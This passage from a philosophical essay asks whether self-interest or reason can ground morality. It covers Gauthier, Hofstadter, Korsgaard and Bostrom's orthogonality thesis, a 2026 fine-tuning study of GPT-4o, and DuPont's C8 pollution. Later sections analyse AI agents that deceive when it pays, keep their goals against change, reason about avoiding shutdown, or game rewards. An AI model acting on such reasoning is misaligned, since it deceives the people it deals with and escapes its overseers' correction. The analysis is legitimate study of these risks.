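Suppose that in a single exchange a player gets 1 for exploiting a partner, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Constrained maximisers make up a share c of the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability m; otherwise both defect. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, she mistakes him for a cooperator with probability x and he exploits her; otherwise both defect.

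A constrained maximiser can expect

c[2m/3 + (1 − m)/3] + (1 − c)(1 − x)/3 = 1/3 + cm/3 − (1 − c)x/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains only when he meets a constrained maximiser and fools her, so he can expect

c[x + (1 − x)/3] + (1 − c)/3 = 1/3 + 2cx/3.

Constraint is the better disposition when cm − (1 − c)x > 2cx, which simplifies to

m/x > (1 + c)/c.

If half the population is constrained, the right side is 1.5/0.5 = 3. Constrained maximisers must then recognise one another more than three times as often as straightforward maximisers exploit them. The requirement changes a great deal with their number:

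| Share of constrained maximisers | m/x must be more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | about 2.1 |

Constrained maximisers need excellent judgement when they are rare, because they meet many people who would exploit them and few who would cooperate. Suppose m is 0.8 and x is 0.2, a ratio of 4. Constraint is then the better strategy only if more than a third of the population has adopted it. This calculation supports Gauthier's claim that a population of constrained maximisers would be stable. A population of straightforward maximisers would also be stable, because anyone who became constrained alone would gain nothing and might be exploited. Good reasoning about one's own interests can therefore sustain either population.

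*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) corrects an earlier version of the argument, in which Gauthier treated any chance of making and keeping agreements as enough to favour constraint. The chance must be large enough to outweigh the losses from exploitation. The paper adds that people must be able to read each other, and that each must also know how good the other is at it and know that the other knows this in turn. Otherwise a constrained maximiser may refuse to cooperate with another for fear that her partner has misread her.

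### The bargain and where it starts

Constrained maximisers cooperate only on fair terms, so Gauthier has to say which terms are fair. He asks what rational people would agree to if they bargained over the gains from working together. Each begins by claiming the most he could get without driving the others away, and then gives something up. Gauthier measures each concession as a share of the largest gain that person could have had, and picks the terms that make the largest share conceded as small as possible. He calls this rule minimax relative concession.

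For example, two farmers can dig an irrigation channel only if they work together. Anna would gain 60 sacks of grain if all the water went to her fields, and Ben would gain 30 if it all went to his. Sending her two thirds of the water would give her 40 sacks and him 10, so Ben would concede two thirds of his largest possible gain. An even split would give her 30 and him 15, so each would concede half. Any other division would make one of them concede more than half.

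The outcome of a bargain depends heavily on what each side has before it starts. Suppose two farmers, Anna and Ben, could each grow 20 sacks alone, but Anna takes 15 of Ben's by force and spends 5 on guards. She has 30 and he has 5. Both would be better off if she dismissed the guards and he handed over 12.5 sacks without a fight. She would then have 32.5 and he would have 7.5, but he would still be a victim of robbery.

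Gauthier excludes such cases with a proviso adapted from John Locke. No one may improve their own position by making another person worse off than that person would have been without them. Anna therefore cannot count the stolen grain, and the two must bargain from 20 sacks each. Gauthier's reason is that an agreement made from the coerced position would not last, because Ben would have no reason to go on handing over his harvest once the guards had gone.

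That would be a good reason if Anna could not bring the guards back, but if she can, Ben may well keep paying. He could refuse any deal that rewards the robbery, but she could equally refuse any deal that doesn't reward it, and self-interest alone does not settle who will give in first. The proviso seems fair because most people already disapprove of robbery, but Gauthier had hoped to derive morality without relying on such attitudes.

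### Acquiring a disposition and acting on it

Critics have been most sceptical of the argument's step from choosing a disposition to choosing an act. It can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. Suppose a millionaire pays $1 million to anyone who swallows a pill that will make them inclined, for the next week, to throw their phone into any river they cross. Taking the pill is sensible. But by the time they reach the first bridge, the money is already in the bank, and they gain nothing by throwing the phone away.

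Gauthier can reply that the millionaire pays for the pill whatever happens at the bridge, whereas partners cooperate with a constrained maximiser only because they correctly foresee that she will keep her word. This difference makes her conduct look much less foolish than throwing away a phone, but it does not quite answer the Foole. His partner has already performed, perhaps after misjudging him, and he wants to know what he would gain by performing now. Browne (2005), in *Morality and rationality*, concludes that Gauthier never shows constraint to be more rewarding than the choices that the Foole and the knave recommend.

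There is also the practical question of how anyone acquires such a disposition. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* objects that Gauthier never specifies a mechanism. People can form habits, and a company can hire managers who would refuse to lie for it. Such measures might well be worthwhile, but they do not really bind someone who can undo them when a large enough gain comes along.

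Gauthier's wider morality raises a separate problem. Anna and Ben could at least sit down and talk, but this morality consists of terms that everyone would have accepted in an imaginary negotiation. It is not obvious why these terms should bind someone who wants only money. A woman who would have sold her house for $10 million last year, for example, has no duty to hand it over now to somebody who never made the offer.

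In *Twenty-Five On* (2013), an essay looking back at his book, Gauthier answered that keeping to the imagined terms brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. Many people happen to want to live in such a society, but a profit maximiser wants to only if voluntary associations are more profitable.

### Better liars and weaker victims

The Foole can also pretend to be a cooperator. Gauthier agrees that this would sometimes be the rational policy, but denies that it always would be, because other people may be too good at detecting the pretence or the strain of keeping it up may be too great. The easiest way to look honest may be to become honest and lose the ability to be dishonest.

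Whether this reply applies to an agent depends on how well he lies. Suppose half the population is constrained, m is 0.8, and straightforward maximisers exploit constrained ones in 10% of their meetings. The ratio is 8, well above 3, so an average person does better to be constrained. By the formulas above, a constrained maximiser can expect to gain 0.35/3 over the payoff for mutual defection. An unusually gifted liar who succeeds in a proportion y of his meetings with constrained maximisers can expect to gain y/3, so he does better to remain a liar if he succeeds more than 35% of the time.

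The self-interested reason to be moral weakens as an agent gets better at deception, and the agent may have it when dealing with clever partners but not with gullible ones. Constrained maximisers have an incentive to improve their judgement in response, and Gauthier expects them to, but whether they keep up is an empirical question. This reason is an unpromising basis for trusting an agent much cleverer than the people it deals with.

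People who have little to offer are worse off still, since even perfect judgement does not help them. Suppose a strong man gets 1 by leaving his neighbour alone, 2 by working with him and 3 by robbing him. If the neighbour cannot fight back, this is not a prisoner's dilemma, because the strong man does better by robbing him than by agreeing to cooperate. If the neighbour then learned a trade that made cooperation worth 4, the strong man would have a reason to respect him. Whether he has such a reason depends on the neighbour's usefulness to him, not on the neighbour's capacity to suffer.

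Gauthier accepted in *Morals by agreement* that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Other philosophers in the social contract tradition, such as T. M. Scanlon, can say that the contract covers only part of morality and that cruelty to an animal is wrong for some other reason. Gauthier cannot say this, because he set out to show that morality binds even people who recognise no such reasons.

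He says that people who work together on fair terms, as the members of an orchestra do, often come to care about one another, and may then be kind to people who can do nothing for them. This is a reasonable account of how human friendship grows, but it relies on human psychology. An agent that wanted only money could cooperate for years without coming to care about anyone.

Even where the theory forbids the right things, it can seem to do so for the wrong reason. Suppose someone steals a blanket from a man sleeping in a doorway, who was entitled to the bargain's protection. On Gauthier's account, the thief has followed a policy that loses him opportunities to cooperate. Most people would say the theft was wrong because it left the man cold. A defender can reply that this reason won't move someone who doesn't care about the man's suffering, so it is useful to have another.

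That defence is sound within limits. Agents that can recognise each other and keep fair bargains will spend less on guards and lawyers and will avoid some wars, even if none of them cares about the others. Much ordinary decency among strangers may work this way. But critics who admire this part of the theory still object that it covers only agents who can help or hinder one another, and leaves the strong free to treat everyone else as they like. They also warn that the wish to give conventional morality a foundation could distort predictions of how very capable agents, including advanced AI systems, will behave.

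### Gauthier's change of mind

Gauthier stopped defending parts of *Morals by agreement* in the 1990s. In a review of *Rational Deliberation*, a 2022 collection of Gauthier's essays, Hurley traces how his view developed. Gauthier came to reject the "dogma that individual actions are rational only if maximizing". In his later essays, the rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma is simply to cooperate, provided the other player does too. He argues that it cannot be fully rational for people to forgo benefits that some of them could have enjoyed without making the rest worse off.

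An outcome that leaves no such benefits is Pareto-optimal. The change closes the gap between disposition and act, since keeping the agreement is now rational in itself. But a Pareto-optimal outcome can still be exploitative. When one firm sends junk and gets 5 while its partner gets 0, the outcome is Pareto-optimal because nobody can make the partner better off without making the cheat worse off. Gauthier therefore adds a fairness requirement that the person who receives the smallest share of his possible gain should receive as large a share as possible. This again favours an even split of the farmers' water.

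In his late essays, Gauthier also recognises reasons besides benefit. He compares morality to friendship. A man who visits a sick friend only because he expects favours in return is not really a friend, and misses what makes friendship worth having. Gauthier argues that, similarly, only people who treat a promise as a reason in itself can gain the benefits of a moral life. Hurley thinks these essays are Gauthier's best work and that a sound theory should move even further from maximising.

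Gauthier's newer arguments are more plausible as an account of how decent people think, but as a reply to the Foole they do less than his earlier work tried to do. The Foole asked why he should count promises as reasons at all, not whether people who already do so should keep them. Gauthier's new answer starts from a conception of rationality that the Foole need not accept.

### Hofstadter and Drescher

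Decision theory offers another way to reach cooperation, without requiring a disposition to pass up gains. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described what he called superrationality in *Scientific American*. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma are equally good at reasoning and know it. Both will find the correct answer, so they will make the same choice. They therefore need to consider only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better for both.

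The players don't have to be certain of matching. Suppose the payoffs are those of the two firms with their crates (5, 3, 1 and 0), and that an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. It expects the other to match it with probability p, whichever choice it makes. Cooperating is worth 3p, since it gets 3 if the other matches and 0 otherwise. Defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p. The agent cooperates when

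3p > 5 − 4p, or p > 5/7.

That is about 71%. At a probability of 90%, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. At 50%, which is what the agent should expect if the other tosses a coin, cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 3.

Hofstadter tried this on twenty friends, many of them scientists. Each made one choice that counted against all nineteen others, with the same payoffs in dollars. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Two of the friends picked at random would have made the same choice only about 56% of the time. On that evidence, expecting a match would have been a mistake, even among clever people who had received the same letter.

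Gary Drescher developed a more ambitious version in *Good and Real* (2006). He argues that an act can be a means to a result it does not cause, as long as the result would hold if one chose the act. He applies this to a puzzle in which a highly reliable predictor puts $1 million in one box only if she foresees that you will leave the $1,000 in a second box. In his variant, both boxes are transparent, so you can see the million. Drescher would still leave the $1,000, because agents who choose that way are the ones who find the million.

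An agent that only treated its choice as evidence would take both boxes, since it could already see their contents. It would also cheat a partner whom it had seen perform first, as the Foole wants to do. By Drescher's reasoning, the agent should perform too, provided that the partner performed because she correctly foresaw how it would choose. He thinks this reasoning supports something close to the golden rule, that people should treat others as they would want to be treated if their positions were reversed.

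Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because they hold that an agent should consider only what its act would cause. The other firm has already packed its crate or will pack it without knowing what this one does, so sending junk is still more profitable whatever the other crate holds. That the two firms' choices match is no reason to cooperate if neither choice influences the other. Suppose a gene makes people both fond of running and likely to live long, but running itself has no effect on health. Discovering a love of running would then be evidence that one will live long, but taking up running would not lengthen anyone's life.

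The objection is persuasive when a common cause shapes people's tastes and they can still choose against those tastes. It is less persuasive when the common cause shapes the reasoning itself. Two copies of a deterministic program given the same inputs must give the same output. A copy that calculates its gain from defecting while the other cooperates is therefore considering an impossible outcome. Philosophers still disagree about such cases. But people and companies are far from exact copies, and their choices may be linked too weakly for the argument to apply.

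Suppose Hofstadter is right that people who reason alike will make the same choice in the same situation. Five chemical plants stand around a lake whose current flows in a circle. Each plant saves 2 a year by dumping its waste, but loses 3 a year if the plant just upstream dumps. If all five dump, each is 1 a year worse off than if none did. Owners who know they reason alike will therefore all refrain.

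If the same plants stand along a river, the one at the top has nobody upstream, so it saves 2 by dumping and suffers nothing. Its owner doesn't need the others' restraint, so he dumps. The second owner can predict this. The waste from above will come whatever he does, so refraining would only cost him 2, and he dumps too. The same reasoning applies to each owner down to the bottom. All five reason perfectly and alike, but the agreement that held around the lake fails because the owner at the top has no reason to want it.

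The owners' calculation leaves out the fishermen who live along either shore. An owner may be able to infer from his own choice what other owners will do, but the fishermen have no waste to dump, so they cannot return his restraint. Even if they reasoned exactly as he does, he would gain nothing by sparing them.

If the five owners had chosen a rule before learning where on the river each plant would stand, they would have banned dumping, because dumping costs each of them 0.4 on average. If they had also not known whether they would be owners or fishermen, they would have had to consider the fishermen too. But the owner at the top knows where his plant is. If he is asked to choose as if he did not, he can answer, like the woman who never sold her house, that he is being asked to keep an agreement he never made.

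## Whether reason alone can supply moral goals

A business owner upstream can admit that his waste harms the fishermen and still ask why that should matter to him. Arguments from self-interest cannot answer this question, because they appeal only to what he already wants. Kant's successors think the owner has reasoned badly. In their view, reason determines what people should aim for as well as how to achieve it, so anyone who thinks carefully enough will give weight to other people's interests, whatever he wanted at the start. If they are right, a sufficiently good reasoner could not remain a pure profit maximiser.

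### Korsgaard on valuing one's own humanity

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, starts from a fact that looks morally neutral. A hungry dog simply goes for the food, but a hungry person can notice her hunger and ask whether it is a good reason to eat now. She needs some answer before she can act.

Korsgaard thinks our reasons to act come from "practical identities", the descriptions under which people value themselves, such as being a mother or a doctor. A doctor has a reason to get up at night for a patient because she values being a doctor. She could give up medicine, but not every such identity, because then she would have no reason to do anything. She needs reasons simply because she is a being who reflects, which is roughly what Korsgaard means by "humanity". So if she takes any of her reasons seriously, she must value the humanity they come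 from. In a passage that Philosophy News reprints, Korsgaard concludes that "you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all".

Korsgaard's last step extends this to other people by arguing that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. If a stranger is hurting you and you ask how he would like it, he cannot hear your words as mere noise. He sees that if you were hurting him, he would resent it and think you had a reason to stop, so he must admit that he has a reason to stop now.

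Most critics see this step as the argument's main gap. The stranger can understand that you have a reason to want him to stop without accepting it as a reason for him to stop. For example, a poker player knows why her opponent would like to see her cards but still keeps them hidden.

Korsgaard had also assumed, at an earlier step, that whatever gives other things their value must itself be valuable. Illness is a counterexample, since it gives medicine its value but nobody values illness. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, she drops this assumption and argues that valuing people just means treating what they choose as worth having, so anyone who treats her own choices this way already values herself. This improves the argument, but a profit maximiser could still treat only its own choices as worth anything.

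### Gewirth on what every agent needs

Alan Gewirth tried to reach morality from the needs of agency in *Reason and Morality* (1978). His argument runs in the first person, and he thought that any agent with a purpose would have to accept each step:

1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good, at least for me.
2. I cannot achieve any purpose without freedom and some basic well-being, so I must regard these as goods I need.
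3. I must therefore hold that others ought not to take them from me, which amounts to claiming a right to them.
4. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
5. Every other agent has the same ground, so I must grant every agent the same right.

Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. Under this principle, an agent that claimed a right to its own freedom while poisoning other people's water would contradict itself. Stuart Armstrong reports in *General Purpose Intelligence* that at least one researcher has used this argument as a starting point for work on the morality of AI.

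Critics usually attack the third step. If I need something, I have a reason to protect it and to hope that others leave it alone, but I don't have to think they would do wrong by taking it. A chess player needs her queen and defends it, yet she doesn't think her opponent does wrong by capturing it. If I never claim a right, the fifth step commits me only to agreeing that every agent has a reason to protect its own freedom.

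Gewirth's defenders reply that nobody can regard freedom as something he must have and also accept that others may take it away. But he can consistently do both if "must have" means only that he cannot do without it. A chess player can think she must have her queen and still accept that her opponent is allowed to take it.

### Declining to be an agent

Korsgaard and Gewirth both try to derive moral rules from what it takes to act at all, an approach called constitutivism. Constitutivists think that anyone who acts has to follow the rules of agency, just as anyone who plays chess has to follow the rules of chess.

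David Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects that the rules of chess give nobody a reason to play chess. He imagines a "shmagent", a creature very like an agent but without whatever feature the constitutivist considers essential to agency. If Korsgaard tells it that it must value its humanity to be an agent, it can reply that it is content to be a shmagent.

Constitutivists often reply that no one can opt out of agency, because asking for a reason to be an agent already involves weighing reasons, which is what agents do. But someone may be unable to leave an activity and still not care about its aim, like a prisoner whose guards force him to play chess. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's rules comes from, and that this has made the objection to constitutivism look stronger than it is.

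In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen (2018) replies more simply that the nature of agency could give agents real reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Similarly, people have a reason to eat even though they have no particular reason to be creatures that need food.

This reply works well enough for people, who cannot easily stop being agents. It is less reassuring about machines, because engineers do not have to build machines that step back from their aims and ask whether those aims are good reasons to act. A program that only searched for profitable policies might run a chemical plant but fail Korsgaard's test for agency, in which case her argument could be sound and still not apply to the program.

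### Discovering moral truths

Moral realists believe that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. A very intelligent being should be good at discovering truths of all kinds, including moral ones, and realists who are optimistic about AI expect it to act on them. They think it would see that making another billion dollars does not justify ruining a village's drinking water, and would stop wanting to make money that way.

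Derek Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He knows that Tuesday's pain will hurt just as much and that the names of days are arbitrary, so he isn't mistaken about the facts or about the means to his ends. His preference still seems irrational. If it is, goals can be irrational as well as means, and the goal of making money regardless of the harm to people might be irrational too.

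Some people see support in the history of science for the idea that reason leads to moral goals. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported the Nazis. Armstrong answers with counterexamples that include the vindictive Newton and two eminent Nazis, the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller. Neither set of examples is a fair sample, and even a fair one would be evidence mostly about people, who share instincts and schooling that a machine might lack.

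*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic. It argues that organisms evolved to learn what they need to survive and flourish, so their intelligence has values built into it. That may well be true, but those values need not benefit others, just as a wolf's values don't benefit sheep.

The realist argument also needs more than realism. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Olle Häggström (2021) says it requires that moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can find them, and that any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% favoured internalism,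 the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

People might not be safe even if all three conditions held. Häggström cites a case from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who named the orthogonality thesis. If the moral truth were that only pleasure matters, a moral superintelligence would have strong reasons to turn all matter, including people, into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

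### Sidgwick's two rational aims

Henry Sidgwick believed that we can discover moral truths by reason, and he worried that those truths might conflict. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he accepts as self-evident that, from an impartial point of view, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. But he also finds it reasonable for each person to care especially about his own happiness, because the difference between one person and another is real and important, and each person lives only his own life.

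Sidgwick's two principles, impartial benevolence and self-interest, usually support the same conduct, since honest and considerate people tend to do well. Sometimes they conflict. An engineer might be able to save strangers from a dangerous car only by ruining his own career, and nobody would ever thank him. He should speak up according to impartial benevolence but keep quiet according to self-interest, and Sidgwick could find no third principle to decide between them. The conflict would disappear if God rewarded virtue in another life, but Sidgwick did not think that ethics could establish this.

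So an agent that found every moral truth might still act rationally in looking after itself. But this does not justify maximising profit for its own sake, because by self-interest Sidgwick meant one's own happiness over a whole life. Someone who piled up money that neither he nor anyone else would ever enjoy would be irrational by both of Sidgwick's standards.

### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

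Hume thinks the search for rational goals is a mistake. He argues in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that we use reason to learn what is true and what causes what, but that this knowledge moves only people who have a relevant desire. If a factory owner learns that his waste is poisoning a village, whether he stops depends on what he cares about. A desire can be unreasonable only in the loose sense that it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that will not work. Hume would find Parfit's man very strange, but would not say he had made an error of reason. He also thought that most people do care about others, which is why his answer to the sensible knave appealed to feeling.

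In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) reaches a similar conclusion about machines. According to his orthogonality thesis, an agent could in principle have "more or less any final goal", however intelligent or unintelligent it was. By intelligence he means something like instrumental rationality.

"More or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal in memory, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which combinations are possible, not how easily engineers could give a machine a particular goal. Bostrom thinks a machine that only counts grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human values.

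The thesis does not depend on Hume. Even if some moral beliefs motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Bostrom also takes no side on whether Parfit's man is irrational, because the man could be a superb planner either way. This removes much of the apparent conflict with the Kantians, since Bostrom can agree with them that a ruthless profit maximiser is not fully rational and still worry about what it will do.

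Armstrong defends a slightly narrower version, which leaves out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use. One of his arguments concerns an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of different actions. If somebody built one, an agent of ordinary ability that wanted only money could list policies, ask the oracle what each would earn and carry out the most profitable. The two together would act like a superintelligent profit maximiser. Anyone who thinks such a maximiser is impossible must therefore think the oracle is impossible too.

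A realist could reply that a superintelligence would refuse to answer when it saw what its customer was planning. But this reply works only if every sufficiently capable forecasting system that could be built would refuse, including those whose designers had tried hard to keep such scruples out. Armstrong thinks this very unlikely, and quotes an online commentator who wondered how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

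Armstrong admits that his arguments fall short of proof for the machines that people could build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people often treat the modest claim that a ruthless superintelligence could exist as though it showed that real AIs are likely to be hostile. The objection is fair, because we cannot infer from that claim how often training would produce such a system.

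### Whether honesty is as useful as money

Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same things as means, which he calls instrumental convergence. An agent can more easily achieve almost any goal if it continues to exist, keeps its present goals, becomes more intelligent, develops better technology and acquires more resources. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips could use spare resources to keep checking that it really had 32. There are exceptions, since acquiring resources may use up more than it gains, and powerful rivals may make it unwise to grab them.

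Bostrom has to argue that an agent whose goal is to count grains of sand would also seek resources, but acquiring resources is already part of a profit maximiser's goal.

If honesty were as generally useful as resources, agents with all sorts of goals would tend to be honest, which would be good news. Bostrom does not list honesty among the instrumental goals that most agents would share, but he describes an agent that loses good deals because nobody trusts it. Much like Gauthier's constrained maximiser, this agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a new final goal and let others verify the change.

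Honesty is less useful than money to an agent whose goals nobody can inspect. Money helps the agent whether or not anyone knows about it, but honesty brings in income mainly by making others trust the agent, and a skilled liar can win that trust too. Accurate beliefs are useful for almost any goal, but an agent can have them and still mislead others.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that honesty also stops being useful to an agent once nobody can punish it for breaking a promise. Bostrom similarly warns about an agent that serves people's interests only while doing so helps it calculate the digits of pi. Its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect that destroying humanity would let it calculate more digits.

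### Müller and Cannon's charge of ambiguity

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the standard argument that AI threatens humanity's existence relies on an ambiguity. They reconstruct it from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

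Müller and Cannon accept the first premise if "intelligence" means a much greater degree of the general intelligence that people have, which includes the ability to reflect on their goals and change them. They accept the second premise if "intelligence" means skill at pursuing whatever goal one is given. They find no single meaning that makes both premises true, so they conclude that the argument fails.

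Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. To be dangerous, it would have to think beyond the board and realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everybody would improve its chances. They ask why a machine capable of these thoughts would never think that some things are more important than winning at Go. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that winning is not the point, and let the child win.

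Dung can grant nearly all of this. A superintelligence might be better than any philosopher at working out what it morally ought to do, and it could reconsider its goals. But it would also need a motive to change them. If its only goal is to make paperclips, it will judge a proposed change of goal by how many paperclips would result, and a machine that gives up that goal will usually make fewer. Similarly, a footballer who wants her team to win has a reason not to start supporting the other side.

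Suppose a profit maximiser expects to earn 100 million if it keeps its goal and 60 million if it comes to care about its customers. The change would cost it 40 million, and it judges the change by profit, so it keeps its goal. It may know that the customers matter morally, but this does not affect its calculation. If customers could see the change and would reward it with enough extra business, the agent would have a reason to change its goal. Häggström describes another exception, in which a stronger machine promises the paperclip maximiser a mountain of paperclips if it devotes itself to preserving ecosystems, and threatens to smash it if it refuses.

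Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people revise their goals after reflection and then act on the new ones. Dung replies that people don't reason themselves out of wanting to breathe, and that a machine's final goal might be more like that desire than like a choice of career. Dung also replies that engineers who use reinforcement learning specify the reward separately from the ability to earn it. For example, some programs have become very good at collecting points in video games by going round in circles, even though players wouldn't consider that a sensible way to play. Häggström suggests that people are flexible about their goals partly because they don't know what they ultimately want, so someone who leaves a bank to teach may have discovered what she valued all along.

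The dispute then depends on whether a consideration can motivate an agent only by serving goals it already has. Dung attributes this assumption to defenders of the orthogonality thesis. It is very close to Hume's view, and Kantians deny it. Häggström admits that his own version of the argument has "a bit of circularity", because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal such as making paperclips. No machine could have such a goal if moral truths motivated every sufficiently intelligent being.

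Dung therefore also considers what would follow if nobody could sincerely judge an act wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. On this view, an ethics professor who writes excellent papers on cruelty but is unmoved by it does not really judge cruelty to be wrong. Likewise, a machine that pronounced killing wrong and then killed everyone would never have made a genuine moral judgement. "This is not comforting," Dung writes. The same reply could be made to Korsgaard about a ruthless machine that fails her test for agency.

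Dung's reply is convincing against the claim that a dangerous superintelligence makes no sense. It is less decisive about which goals real systems will have, and Dung leaves open whether learning to solve a wide range of problems might require certain kinds of goals. The dispute matters less for a profit maximiser than the argument's title suggests, because Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do a great deal of damage.

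### A language model tuned towards self-interest or towards Kant

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o to act as *homo economicus*, who cares only about his own payoff, and another to act as *homo moralis*, who is partly Kantian. Each copy learned from 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing.

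*Homo moralis* chooses the action with the highest value of

(1 − κ) × (my expected payoff) + κ × (my payoff if the other player did as I do).

The weight κ (kappa) runs from 0, for pure self-interest, towards 1, and Lu and colleagues set it at 0.5. Suppose such an agent is one of the two firms with the sealed crates and is sure that its partner will send junk. Sending sound parts is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and sending junk is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The agent therefore sends sound parts even though it expects its partner to cheat.

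The researchers then tested the models in several games, including one in which two copies of a model set prices as rival sellers for 300 rounds. The competitive price in that game was 1.47, and the monopoly price was 1.93.

| | People | GPT-4o before tuning | Self-interested version | Partly Kantian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Returned the other's cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
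| Average price when told to protect long-run profit | – | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Average price when told that undercutting wins sales | – | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

The clearest difference is in the second row. Once the other player had cooperated, the self-interested version always took advantage, while the partly Kantian version usually did not. The Kantian pair also charged customers lower prices, but the price differences are tentative because there were only three runs for each instruction.

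Neither version had quite learned the preference that its trainers intended. In one game, the self-interested version cooperated every time, although by its own forecasts cooperating first was worth about 27 points and defecting about 50. The Kantian version's low prices are odder, because its formula values a price by what a seller would earn if the *other seller* charged the same, and both sellers earn most when both charge the monopoly price. Solving the game for two such sellers gives a price of about 1.71, well above the competitive level. A strict *homo moralis* would have charged customers more than a seller who maximised each round's profit, because it considers what would happen if the other players acted as it does, and the customers, like the fishermen on the river, are not players.

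The self-interested version's answers about self-driving cars were closer to those of Dung's unmoved professor. It gave the maximum score of 100 to the view that a car should save as many lives as possible, even if that means sacrificing its passengers. Its stated willingness to buy such a car averaged 87.5 out of 100 when the other passenger was a co-worker, but 20 when the other passenger was a family member. The Kantian version's willingness hardly changed. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers show that a language model's stated choices can change while its moral verdicts stay the same.

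The experiment supports a modest version of the orthogonality thesis. A few hundred examples pushed copies of the same model towards quite different choices, while their accuracy on short factual questions stayed close to the original's. The experiment cannot settle whether reason supplies moral goals, because neither copy reached its preferences by reasoning. Lu and colleagues chose the preferences and supplied the worked answers, and OpenAI had already trained the model to be helpful and inoffensive.

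They also tried two models built for stronger reasoning, o3-mini and o4-mini, without tuning. These models almost never cooperated, except by accepting other players' offers for splitting a sum of money. This is the opposite of what we would expect if better reasoning brought better morals. But the instructions presented the games as a way to earn points, and OpenAI had designed both models mainly for science, mathematics and programming, so they may just have been better at finding the choices that would earn the most points.

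## Whether companies that do harm end up paying for it

If skilled reasoning doesn't lead to moral goals, people who deal with a profit maximiser have to hope that harming them is unprofitable. Large companies are the best-studied profit seekers. Many have lasted for generations and employ skilled forecasters, and lawsuits have made some of their files public. By the test g > h(F + π/r), harm becomes unprofitable when people discover it often enough and discovery costs the company enough. Researchers have tried to measure both how often harm is discovered and how much discovery costs.

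In a 2022 poll of leading financial economists, 47% denied that profit maximisation creates significant negative externalities, and 30% thought that it does. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) cites this poll, then describes a case that counts against the more common view.

### What DuPont knew about C8

DuPont, an American chemical company, made Teflon at a plant in West Virginia using a chemical called PFOA, or C8. It released C8 into the air, the Ohio River and local landfills from 1951 to 2013. Shapira and Zingales reconstruct its decisions from thousands of internal documents that came out in court. They chose DuPont because it seemed an unlikely offender. It had a reputation for thinking long term and treating people well, and it could easily afford to control its waste.

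By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1979 a company laboratory reported that C8 killed dogs. By then DuPont also knew that C8 does not break down in nature and builds up in human blood. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, warned of eye and nostril defects in unborn rats. DuPont monitored the babies of seven workers who had handled C8 while pregnant, and two had similar defects. The company moved women out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbours.

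In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from their own homes and from public fountains near the plant, and tests found C8 in it. The heads of DuPont's business units met that May to decide what to do. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping the use of C8, but the executives feared for a business that earned $100–200 million a year. They could have kept the business and burned the waste in an incinerator, which would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Instead they kept using C8 without an incinerator and more than doubled production.

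An independent panel of scientists later linked C8 to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. About 70,000 people had drunk the contaminated water.

### Whether the pollution paid

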